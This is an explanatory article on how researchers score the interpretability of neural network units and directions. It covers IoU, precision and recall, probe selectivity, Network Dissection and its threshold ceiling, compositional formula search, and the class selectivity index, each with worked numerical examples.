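# Measuring the interpretability of neural networks: alignment scores, selectivity, probes and tests with known answers

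## What an interpretability score measures

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose a network's design and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find something they can describe in words, such as a neuron that becomes active on pictures of dogs. They then give the description a score, a number that shows how well it fits. Many such scores exist. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of them for just one task, judging short written descriptions of single parts of a network.

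### Units, layers and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, and transforms it into a new list, which it passes on. Activations vary with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. A language model produces a list of activations at every layer for every token (a word or part of one). *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. This model has 8 layers, with 512 activations per move at each layer.

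A neuron is one entry in the list. Oikarinen and colleagues use the broader term "unit" for anything that turns an input into a single number, including a neuron, a channel of an image network (a sheet of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture), and a weighted sum of neurons. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum is 5. Geometrically, the list of activations is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, the weights are an arrow in that space, and the sum measures how far the point lies along the arrow. For this reason, a weighted sum of neurons is usually called a direction. A single neuron is the direction along one axis.

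Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the part of the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that some layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the axes meaningful (a "privileged basis"). The residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no such step. One could rotate all its axes, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get the same computation, so there is little reason to expect its single neurons to mean anything.

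Even where the axes are privileged, many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to each other. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons. For example, two neurons might represent three concepts, with A along the first axis, B along the second and C halfway between. The first neuron then responds to both A and C. C registers most strongly along its own direction, but A and B still register there at about 0.7 of full strength. This interference becomes small in a space of hundreds of dimensions, which has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez and colleagues caution that neurons with several meanings do not prove it, since such neurons can also arise when there are enough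 neurons for each concept to have its own.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a network that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe trained to identify each word's part of speech.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

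$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, each $d_i$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of direction $i$. For any one input, $f_i(x)$ is zero for most $i$. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one concept.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues describe a well-studied circuit in which two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, and the later head uses this to find the C that followed the first B.

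### Counting how well a unit matches a concept

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 inputs through a network and records how strongly one unit activates on each. People have labelled which inputs contain some concept. Activation is a continuous value, so the researcher needs a cut-off above which the unit counts as active. If the researcher counts the top 1% of activations as active, the unit is active on 10 inputs. The concept is present in 20 inputs, and the unit is active on 8 of them.

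| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Unit inactive | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Several standard scores follow from these counts. For comparison, the last column gives the average value of each score for a unit active on 10 random inputs. On average, the concept would be present in 0.2 of those 10 inputs.

| Score | Calculation | This unit | Random unit |
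|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active cases with the concept | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Share of concept cases that activate the unit | 8 / 20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 8 / 22 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| F1 | 16 / 30 | 0.53 | 0.013 |
| Accuracy | 986 / 1,000 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

A unit with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.40 can seem like a good detector if a researcher reports only its precision, even though it misses more than half of the cases where the concept is present. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of cases where the unit is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true, so both false alarms and misses lower the score. They also lower F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank any set of units identically.

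Accuracy is the least trustworthy of these scores because it counts every input on which unit and concept agree, including those where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Here, those inputs make up 978 of the 986 agreements, and a unit that never became active would score 0.98. Oikarinen and colleagues found that, for this reason, accuracy often failed to tell a correct description from a badly distorted one. The problem is worst for units that are rarely active, as SAE latents are by design.

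Both scores also depend on the cut-off for counting the unit as active, which has no single correct value. If a lower cut-off made the unit active on 30 inputs, including 16 of the 20 with the concept, the share of active cases with the concept would fall to 0.53, while IoU would rise to 16/34, or 0.47.

Either of the two shares, used alone, can give a perfect score to an inaccurate description. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit is active on the first three. All three show animals, so "animal" scores 1 on the share of active cases with the concept, even though it is too broad. Both dogs activate the unit, so "dog" scores 1 on the share of concept cases that activate it, even though it is too narrow. IoU gives "animal" 0.5, "dog" 0.67 and "pet" 1.

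Both shares are reported as precision and recall, but papers differ on which is which. Precision is the share of predicted cases that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that are predicted, so the names depend on whether the unit predicts the concept or the concept predicts the unit. Karvonen and colleagues treat an SAE latent as a classifier for the concept, which gives the unit above precision 0.80 and recall 0.40. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), the description predicts when the neuron will be active, so the same unit would have precision 0.40 and recall 0.80. Both conventions are valid, and IoU, F1 and accuracy are the same under either.

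"Selectivity" refers to two unrelated measures. The class selectivity index measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more a unit responds to the class that activates it most than to the other classes on average. Belinkov defines probe selectivity as a probe's performance on the real task minus its performance on a control task, in which the labels are random and only memorising them can help. A probe with accuracy 0.95 on the real labels and 0.75 on the random ones has a selectivity of 0.20, which does not measure whether any neuron responds more to dogs than to cats.

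### Four questions

Researchers use scores to answer at least four different questions: whether a unit matches a concept, whether a property can be read from the activations, whether the network uses that property, and whether the analysis has recovered the network's true structure. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that papers often describe evidence of correlation in causal terms, a problem that is easier to see when these questions are kept separate.

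A property may be perfectly readable from a layer even when no single unit in that layer matches it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reports that rotating the axes of one layer of an image network reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, although the rotated layer held exactly the same information.

A probe can also read information from a unit that the network doesn't use. For example, a small network might take three numbers, a, b and c, and output their sum, while one of its units holds a copy of b that no later step takes in. A probe would read b from that unit without error, even though the unit contributes nothing to the output. To find out what a network uses, one has to change something inside it and see whether the output changes.

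The simplest change is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and checking how the output changes. Suppose a researcher suspects that a unit u in the tiny network holds a + b, and that a later step adds c. On the input (1, 2, 4), u is 3 and the output is 7. Setting u to zero lowers the output to 4, so the output depends on u. But the result can vary with the replacement. If a + b averages 3 over the dataset, replacing u with its average leaves this output at 7, so u appears unused even though the network uses it to compute the output.

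An interchange intervention tests a more exact claim. The researcher runs a second input, (5, 1, 9), copies its activation at u into the run on (1, 2, 4), and compares the output with a prediction. If u holds a + b, the copied value is 6 and the output should be 6 + 4 = 10. If u held only a, and b reached the output by another route, the output would be 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. The researcher could read u directly in this toy network, but in a real network the quantity may be spread over many neurons on an unknown scale. The output can still be checked against the prediction.

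Joshi and colleagues discuss a more realistic case, a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both these activations and refusal. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This still doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention will work on new attempts to get round the model's refusals.

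Recovering the true structure is the most demanding of the four, because several structures may fit everything a researcher has measured. A successful SAE gives a sparse dictionary that reconstructs the activations well, but another dictionary with different directions might do so equally well. Ablating a circuit may break a behaviour without showing that the circuit is its only source. According to Joshi and colleagues, such evidence identifies a class of explanations that no available test can tell apart, and researchers should state which class that is. This seems right, though most published scores come with much less information.

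### Ground truth and proxy metrics

A score for a network trained on ordinary text or images can't be checked against the ground truth, because nobody knows which concepts the network represents or how it computes with them. Karvonen and colleagues used board games for this reason. There is no list of the concepts an SAE should find in a language model, but for chess one can at least list 768 candidates of the form "there is a white knight on f3" (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares) and look for them. They admit that this list still reflects what researchers expect to find.

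A definition given by Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, shows exactly what is missing. To measure how far an SAE's latents mix concepts, they take the cosine of the angle between a latent and the true direction of each concept, square it, and keep the largest result. Call that number $s$. With $m$ latents, the degree of mixing is

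$$P = 1 - \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_m}{m}$$

A latent that points exactly along one concept's direction has an $s$ of 1, and an SAE made only of such latents has a $P$ of 0. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concept directions has an $s$ of 0.5, and an SAE made only of those has a $P$ of 0.5. Nobody can evaluate the formula on a real language model, because nobody knows the concepts' true directions.

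So researchers use proxy metrics, scores that stand in for a quantity they cannot measure directly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that its metrics are proxies, since it assumes no predefined list of concepts. For example, it computes a redundancy rate among the most dominant latents to judge whether they encode different concepts. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it tracks the quantity it replaces, and that is hard to test. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any valid stand-in for $P$ must meet, then tested existing metrics on SAEs for the language models Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used metrics clearly passed. Even meeting these necessary conditions would not have proved that a metric tracks $P$.

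A score can also fail by changing when the network has not. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) distinguishes reliability, whether a score is consistent, from validity, whether it captures interpretability at all. The study varied four parts of the procedure for scoring automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, and found that the rankings of latents were unstable. It did not test validity, because an inconsistent score cannot be valid.

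The other option is to test a score against a known answer. Researchers can generate data from concepts they chose, or compile a known program into a network's weights so that they know the circuit in advance, and then check whether the score picks out the right answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes the standing concern that results on artificial networks may not carry over to networks that learned from ordinary data.

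## Matching single units to labelled concepts

Most research on matching single units to concepts builds on Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 for networks that classify images. The researcher compares every unit with every concept in a large set of labelled images, measures each match with IoU, and gives the unit its best-matching label. This takes no human judgement once the images have labels, but two cut-offs determine which concepts a unit can match.

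### How Network Dissection works

The labelled images come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing ones. Its labels fall into six categories.

| Category | Labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Broden has 1,197 different labels. (The rows add up to more, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.) One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most of the others mark exact outlines. Software assigned one colour label to every pixel.

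Each unit is a channel, so it gives a grid of activations for each image, one for each region. For each unit, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all locations across all the images. This makes every unit active equally often, whatever the scale of its activations. The grid is much coarser than the image (14 by 14 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16), so they enlarge it by interpolation to the size of the labelled outlines. The unit's active area is wherever the enlarged map exceeds the threshold.

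The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the unit's active area in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with the concept. The sums come before the division, which gives more weight to images where the concept or the active area is large. Suppose the overlap is 50 locations out of a union of 100 in one image, and 0 out of 10 in another. The score is 50/110, or 0.45, whereas the average of the two separate IoUs would be 0.25. The sums also leave out any image that has no label from the concept's category, because the five source datasets did not all label the same kinds of thing.

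A unit counts as a detector of the concept it matches best if their IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one detector. For example, a layer with five dog detectors and one lamp detector has a score of two.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, used this count to compare five network designs. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Some of the results make sense. For instance, a network trained to add colour to grey images never received colour as input, and it had almost no colour detectors. But the count also favours large networks, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. VGG came first when they divided by the number of units. Tripling the width of the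 last convolutional layer in a modified AlexNet, from 256 units to 768, produced many more unique detectors with almost no change in accuracy.

### A ceiling on the score

An IoU of 0.04 is a very low threshold for small concepts. Suppose the images have a million locations in total, so that each unit is active at 5,000. If a concept also covers 5,000 locations, an overlap of 385 is enough, since 385 / (5,000 + 5,000 − 385) is just over 0.04. The unit gets the label even though 92% of its active area lies outside the concept. That overlap of 385 is still well above chance, since a random unit would overlap the concept at only about 25 locations.

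For large concepts, the same bar is impossible to clear. Let the concept cover a share $p$ of the area, with $p$ above 0.5%. The overlap can't be larger than the unit's active area, and the union can't be smaller than the concept, so

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{0.005}{p}$$

| Share of area covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
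| 20% | 0.025 |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area can never have a detector. If sky covers 20%, a unit that is active only on sky scores at most 0.025 and fails, while the unit in the previous example passes with 92% of its activity outside the concept. When a concept covers a fraction $p$ below 0.5%, the maximum score is $p/0.005$, so concepts that cover less than 0.02% of the area can't have a detector either.

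This calculation assumes that the unit is active on 0.5% of the area of the images that enter the score. Bau and colleagues set the activation threshold over the whole dataset, but the IoU uses only images with a label from the right category. Every pixel has a colour, so for colours the two sets are the same and the assumption holds, except for small changes from the interpolation. In other categories, a unit may be more active on the scored images than elsewhere. If it were active on 2% of their area, the ceiling would be $0.02/p$, and a concept could cover up to half of the area and still pass.

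Zhou and colleagues tried thresholds that left units active at 0.25% to 4% of locations. With looser thresholds, more units matched colours, textures and large regions. At the usual threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser one both matched "brown". The ceiling must account for some of this, since at 4% it no longer excludes any concept that covers less than the entire area. Zhou and colleagues defend the strict threshold on the grounds that it brings out the specific concepts that distinguish one unit from another. They also report that changing the 0.04 cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ordering of networks. This is a fair defence of comparisons between networks, but a weaker defence of any particular unit's label, which can depend on an arbitrary threshold.

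### How people judged the labels

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, to recognise places, then asked online workers to check the labels for its units. For each unit, workers saw 15 images with highlights on the patches that activated the unit most strongly, and decided whether a phrase described most of those patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same unit. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a description.

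| Layer | Units tested | Human description judged correct | Network Dissection label judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are fairly good in the last layer and poor in the first, where Bau and colleagues say that Broden has too few suitable colours and textures. Zhou and colleagues report that, at conv5, workers accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. For the same units, workers accepted 90% of the human descriptions where the label was an object and 96% where it was a texture.

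The 71% is a share of 194 units, and the other 62 units in the layer had no agreed description. The workers saw only the patches where the unit was most active, so they could notice that a "dog" unit was active on cats, but not that it missed most dogs. A rejected label is sometimes a matter of wording. One unit that people described as "windows" got the label "chequered" from Network Dissection, and it's hard to say which is wrong.

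### Rotating the axes

Suppose one unit measures how dog-like a region is and another how lamp-like it is. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, one equal to 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × lamp and the other to 0.71 × dog − 0.71 × lamp. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network loses no information. But neither new unit matches "dog" or "lamp" nearly as well as the original units did.

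Bau and colleagues found that a random rotation of all 256 units in AlexNet's conv5 reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller falls. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects, and the count fell in both. To check that a network can learn from the rotated layer, they retrained the layers above it. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation.

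The experiment was a reply to earlier researchers who had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units. They had looked at the images that activate a unit most, which can be misleading. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a rotated unit's top images all seemed to show heads, yet its IoU with "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit. The experiment is convincing evidence that, at least in AlexNet, the network's own axes match labelled concepts far more often than random directions do.

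The experiment leaves open whether other concepts lie along directions that are neither axes nor random. In a space with 256 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.06, so they are almost at right angles. If the network stored "lamp" along a combination of 40 units, the original axes would miss it and a random rotation almost certainly would too, so neither count of unique detectors would include it.

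A result from batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, supports the same conclusion. AlexNet trained with it was slightly more accurate than AlexNet trained without it (50.5% against about 50%) but had far fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. If so, the network may have learned much the same concepts but represented them in different directions. The number of unique detectors is best read as a measure of how well concepts line up with single units, and is a poor estimate of how many concepts a layer represents.

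### Concepts spread over many units

To find a concept that lies along a combination of units, one has to search for the combination. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for the 682 Broden concepts with outlines. They kept Network Dissection's threshold $T_k$ for each unit and learned a weight $w_k$ for each unit and concept. At each location they compute

$$\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k > T_k]$$

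where $A_k$ is the unit's activation and the bracketed term is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. The location counts as showing the concept if the sum is positive. If three units have weights of 2, 1 and −2, a location where the first two are active has a sum of 3 and counts. A location where the last two are active has a sum of −1 and doesn't.

A combination of units includes each single unit as a special case, with every other weight at zero, so it could hardly do worse on the images used to fit it. Fong and Vedaldi therefore tested on separate images. The combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. They attributed the remaining cases mostly to concepts with few training images or very small objects, which make the weights hard to learn. In conv5, performance peaked with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for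 objects and 128 for colours.

These scores are not comparable with Network Dissection's, although both are called IoU. Fong and Vedaldi calculate IoU only on images that contain the concept, so false alarms in other images do not lower the score. For example, a "dog" unit that is also active on every cat would not be penalised for cats in pictures without dogs.

Network Dissection found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as putting the pieces of a picture in order. Fong and Vedaldi found that combining units improved scores five- or six-fold in these networks, compared with two- to four-fold in networks trained on labels. Some of the concepts that seemed to be missing were therefore present but spread across more units.

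Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights to labelled examples, so each combination is a kind of probe. Its success shows that the concept can be read from the layer, but not that the network uses it.

### Units that match several concepts

Network Dissection keeps one label per unit, even if the unit responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces the single label with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The formula is found by beam search, which starts with the best single concepts, extends each with AND, OR or NOT and another concept, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats.

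"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify places, using either single concepts or logical formulas of up to ten concepts. The mean intersection over union (IoU) between the regions where a unit is active and the regions that match its label was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. One unit had the label "bullring" and an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and reached an IoU of 0.17, so the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

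Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 random units. They judged that 69% described some meaningful combination and that 31% included unrelated concepts. In some of the meaningful cases, the words had little in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

A higher IoU is weak evidence that a longer formula is better, because longer formulas nearly always score higher. Suppose a formula has an overlap of $I$ and a union of $U$, and OR adds a new concept with $h$ locations inside the unit's active area and $e$ outside it, none of them already covered by the formula. The IoU becomes

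$$\frac{I + h}{U + e}$$

which is an improvement whenever $h/e$ is greater than the old IoU. When the IoU is 0.06, it pays to add any concept with just 6% of its area inside the unit's active area. The search will often find such a concept among more than a thousand, whether or not it has anything to do with the others. The formulas are useful because people can read them and see a pattern, as with the sports grounds, and the score alone can't confirm that the pattern is real.

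Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards most candidates early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that is certain to find the highest IoU among formulas of up to three concepts. It calculates an upper limit on the IoU each partial formula could reach and drops those that cannot beat the best found so far. On Broden, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. For the units that differed, the optimal formulas raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet, although the DenseNet increase crosses the usual cut-off.

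In some cases, beam search and the optimal search returned formulas with the same IoU but different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, although the dataset contains none. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the data equally well and doesn't imply this. Only new images could show which formula is right, since searching for a higher IoU cannot distinguish them.

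### Activity below the top 0.5%

All of these methods ignore the other 99.5% of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and found the best three-concept formula for each range. The units again came from the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places.

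| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Units with a "default" formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas for the lowest activations had the highest IoU, but they were mostly lists of colours and other very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few appeared for unit after unit. La Rosa and colleagues also ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and got formulas of this sort for every activation range. They call these default labels, meaning the labels the search returns when there is no concept to find.

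The high scores are what one would expect by chance. If a unit is active on a share $a$ of the area and an unrelated concept covers a share $p$, their IoU will be about

$$\frac{ap}{a + p - ap}$$

The IoU expected by chance is 0.25 when $a$ is one third and $p$ is one half, but below 0.005 when $a$ is 0.5% and $p$ is 5%. An IoU of 0.09 for the highest activations can therefore be much better evidence of a match than 0.27 for the lowest, and averaging the two makes little sense. A fixed cut-off of 0.04 is only reasonable when the active area is small.

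The middle ranges do seem to be meaningful, since they rarely had default formulas and, in many units, the concepts became more specific as activation rose. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly narrow contexts. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand, they judged that only about 15% had related concepts in every range, though they warn that this is subjective. Many units that look like detectors of a single concept in the top 0.5% of activations respond to other things at lower activations.

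### Concepts missing from the label set

A unit that responds consistently to something Broden does not label will still have a low IoU, so a low score may reflect either a gap in the labels or an inconsistent unit. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of an unlabelled concept. They also mention concepts narrower than any label, such as the legs of wooden stools. A unit that responds only to these would score badly on "chair".

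Adding labels by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to models that connect images with text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Features* introduces MILAN, a procedure that writes an open-ended description of each unit instead of choosing from a list. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, keep the IoU but replace the human outlines with the output of a segmentation model built on a vision-language model. The user enters any list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel to the most likely one. The search for formulas then runs as before. If the results suggest a missing concept, the user can add it and rerun the model.

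La Rosa and Gilpin compared human outlines with generated ones on 512 units, using the same images and list of concepts. For the highest of five activation ranges, the mean IoU was 0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with generated ones. For the lowest range, it was 0.219 with human outlines and 0.212 with generated ones. The generated outlines appear to be a workable substitute when nobody has labelled the images.

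A slightly higher IoU does not mean the model's outlines are better than human ones, because the score now measures agreement between two networks and will rise if both make the same mistakes. The outlines also depend on which other concepts the user lists. If the list includes "dog" but not "wolf", the model may well label wolves as "dog", and a unit that responds to both will look like a good dog detector.

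### Units in language networks

In text, which has no outlines, a unit can be matched to a concept by checking whether a word or property is present whenever the unit is active. Mu and Andreas did this with a network that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They counted a unit as active when its activation was above zero, and their concepts were mostly individual words and parts of speech. One unit was active when the first sentence, but not the second, contained "man", which is a crude sign of contradiction.

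In this network, the higher a unit's IoU, the less accurate the network tended to be on inputs that activated the unit (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas's explanation for the negative correlation is that a unit with a simple description in terms of words is probably a shortcut, since the task requires more than spotting words. A high concept alignment score therefore doesn't show that a unit is useful.

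Chance matches are a problem here too. One unit had an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that was true of most sentence pairs containing a noun, but Mu and Andreas list the unit as unclear despite this score. Two unrelated properties that are each true of three-quarters of the inputs would have an IoU of 0.6.

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) matched units to concepts without labels or IoU. They studied convolutional networks that read text one character at a time to translate or classify it. For each unit, they took the ten training sentences with the highest average activation and broke them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each of these candidates until it was as long as an average sentence ("the ball the ball the ball…"), fed the result to the network, and recorded the unit's average activation. The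 three candidates with the highest values became the unit's concepts. One unit's concepts were "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another's were "sure", "know" and "aware".

Na and colleagues used repetition because the more obvious measures favoured long phrases. One such measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a phrase appears in the top sentences with how often it appears overall. A word that occurs in 1% of all sentences and in all ten of the top ones is 100 times more common there. A long phrase that occurs once in a million sentences, and happens to be in one of the ten, is 100,000 times more common. They also tried deleting each candidate to see how far the activation fell. Deleting "hit the ball" can lower it more than deleting "hit" simply because the phrase includes the word.

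To test the results, they define a unit's concept selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ is the unit's mean activation on text with its concepts, $\mu_-$ is the mean on training sentences without them, and the denominator is the range of its activations over all training sentences. If the activations run from 0 to 10, with means of 4 and 1, the selectivity is 0.3. The idea is adapted from work on class selectivity, but the formula is different.

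Selectivity was highest for the repeated text, which was almost inevitable because Na and colleagues had chosen the concepts for their high activation on that text. Ordinary training sentences that contain the concepts provide better evidence, and they also scored higher than random sentences in every dataset. But the method assigns three concepts to every unit, even when the match is weak, and has no equivalent of the 0.04 cut-off for a unit that matches nothing.

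## Class selectivity of single neurons

The class selectivity index compares a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the other classes. It needs only class labels, whereas Network Dissection needs images with outlined concepts and a cut-off for counting a unit as active. Researchers have used the index mostly to test whether neurons that respond more strongly to one class matter more to a network than others. Their results conflict, partly because they removed different sets of neurons and measured different kinds of accuracy.

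### From visual cortex to image classifiers

Neuroscientists often measure a cell's preference for one stimulus over another by dividing the difference between its two responses by their sum. A cell that fires 30 times a second for vertical bars and 10 times for horizontal ones has an orientation selectivity of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. Dividing by the sum lets researchers compare cells with very different firing rates. *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026) uses the measure on a simulated visual cortex.

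Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the idea to classes:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation across all the other classes. For a channel in an image network, the activation is first averaged over the whole image. The index is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. An index of $s$ means that $\mu_{\max}$ is $(1+s)/(1-s)$ times $\mu_{-\max}$, so 0.35 corresponds to about twice as much activation and 0.8 to nine times as much.

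The formula only makes sense if activations are never negative, as is the case after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Class means of 0.2 and −0.1, for example, would give an index of 3. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this problem in the image-text model CLIP by using absolute values in the denominator. It also replaces the mean of the other classes with the mean of all classes, so a unit active for just one class out of ten scores 0.82 instead of 1. Because of such differences, figures from different papers are not always comparable.

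Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a constant leaves the index unchanged, but adding a constant does not. If the means are 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 0.8. Adding 1 to every activation reduces it to 0.27, although the unit separates the classes just as well.

### Three units and six measures

Suppose a task has ten classes with 10,000 images each, and every unit is either on (1) or off (0). A "dog unit" is on for 90% of dog images and 10% of the images in each of the other classes. A "half-and-half unit" is on for every image in five of the classes and for no images in the other five. A "rare unit" is on for 1% of cat images and no other images.

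| Measure | Dog unit | Half-and-half unit | Rare unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.80 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Precision of the top images | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Ranking-based index | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Kullback-Leibler selectivity (bits) | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The half-and-half unit has a low index because four of the nine other classes also activate it fully. The mean over those nine classes is 4/9, so the index is (1 − 4/9)/(1 + 4/9), or 0.38, even though the unit divides the classes perfectly into two groups. The rare unit has a perfect index even though it misses 99% of cats, because the index depends on the ratio between the means, not on their size.

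Precision here is the share of the images that activate a unit most which come from a single class. The ranking-based index also uses only the top images. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, take the $N$ images that activate a neuron most, count the smallest number of classes $M$ that account for a chosen share of the activation, and compute

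$$\frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

They counted every class among the top 100 images. With only ten classes, the index can't fall below 0.91, so it is informative only when there are many classes, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000. Like precision, it gives the rare unit the maximum score, because the top images don't include the cats that the unit missed.

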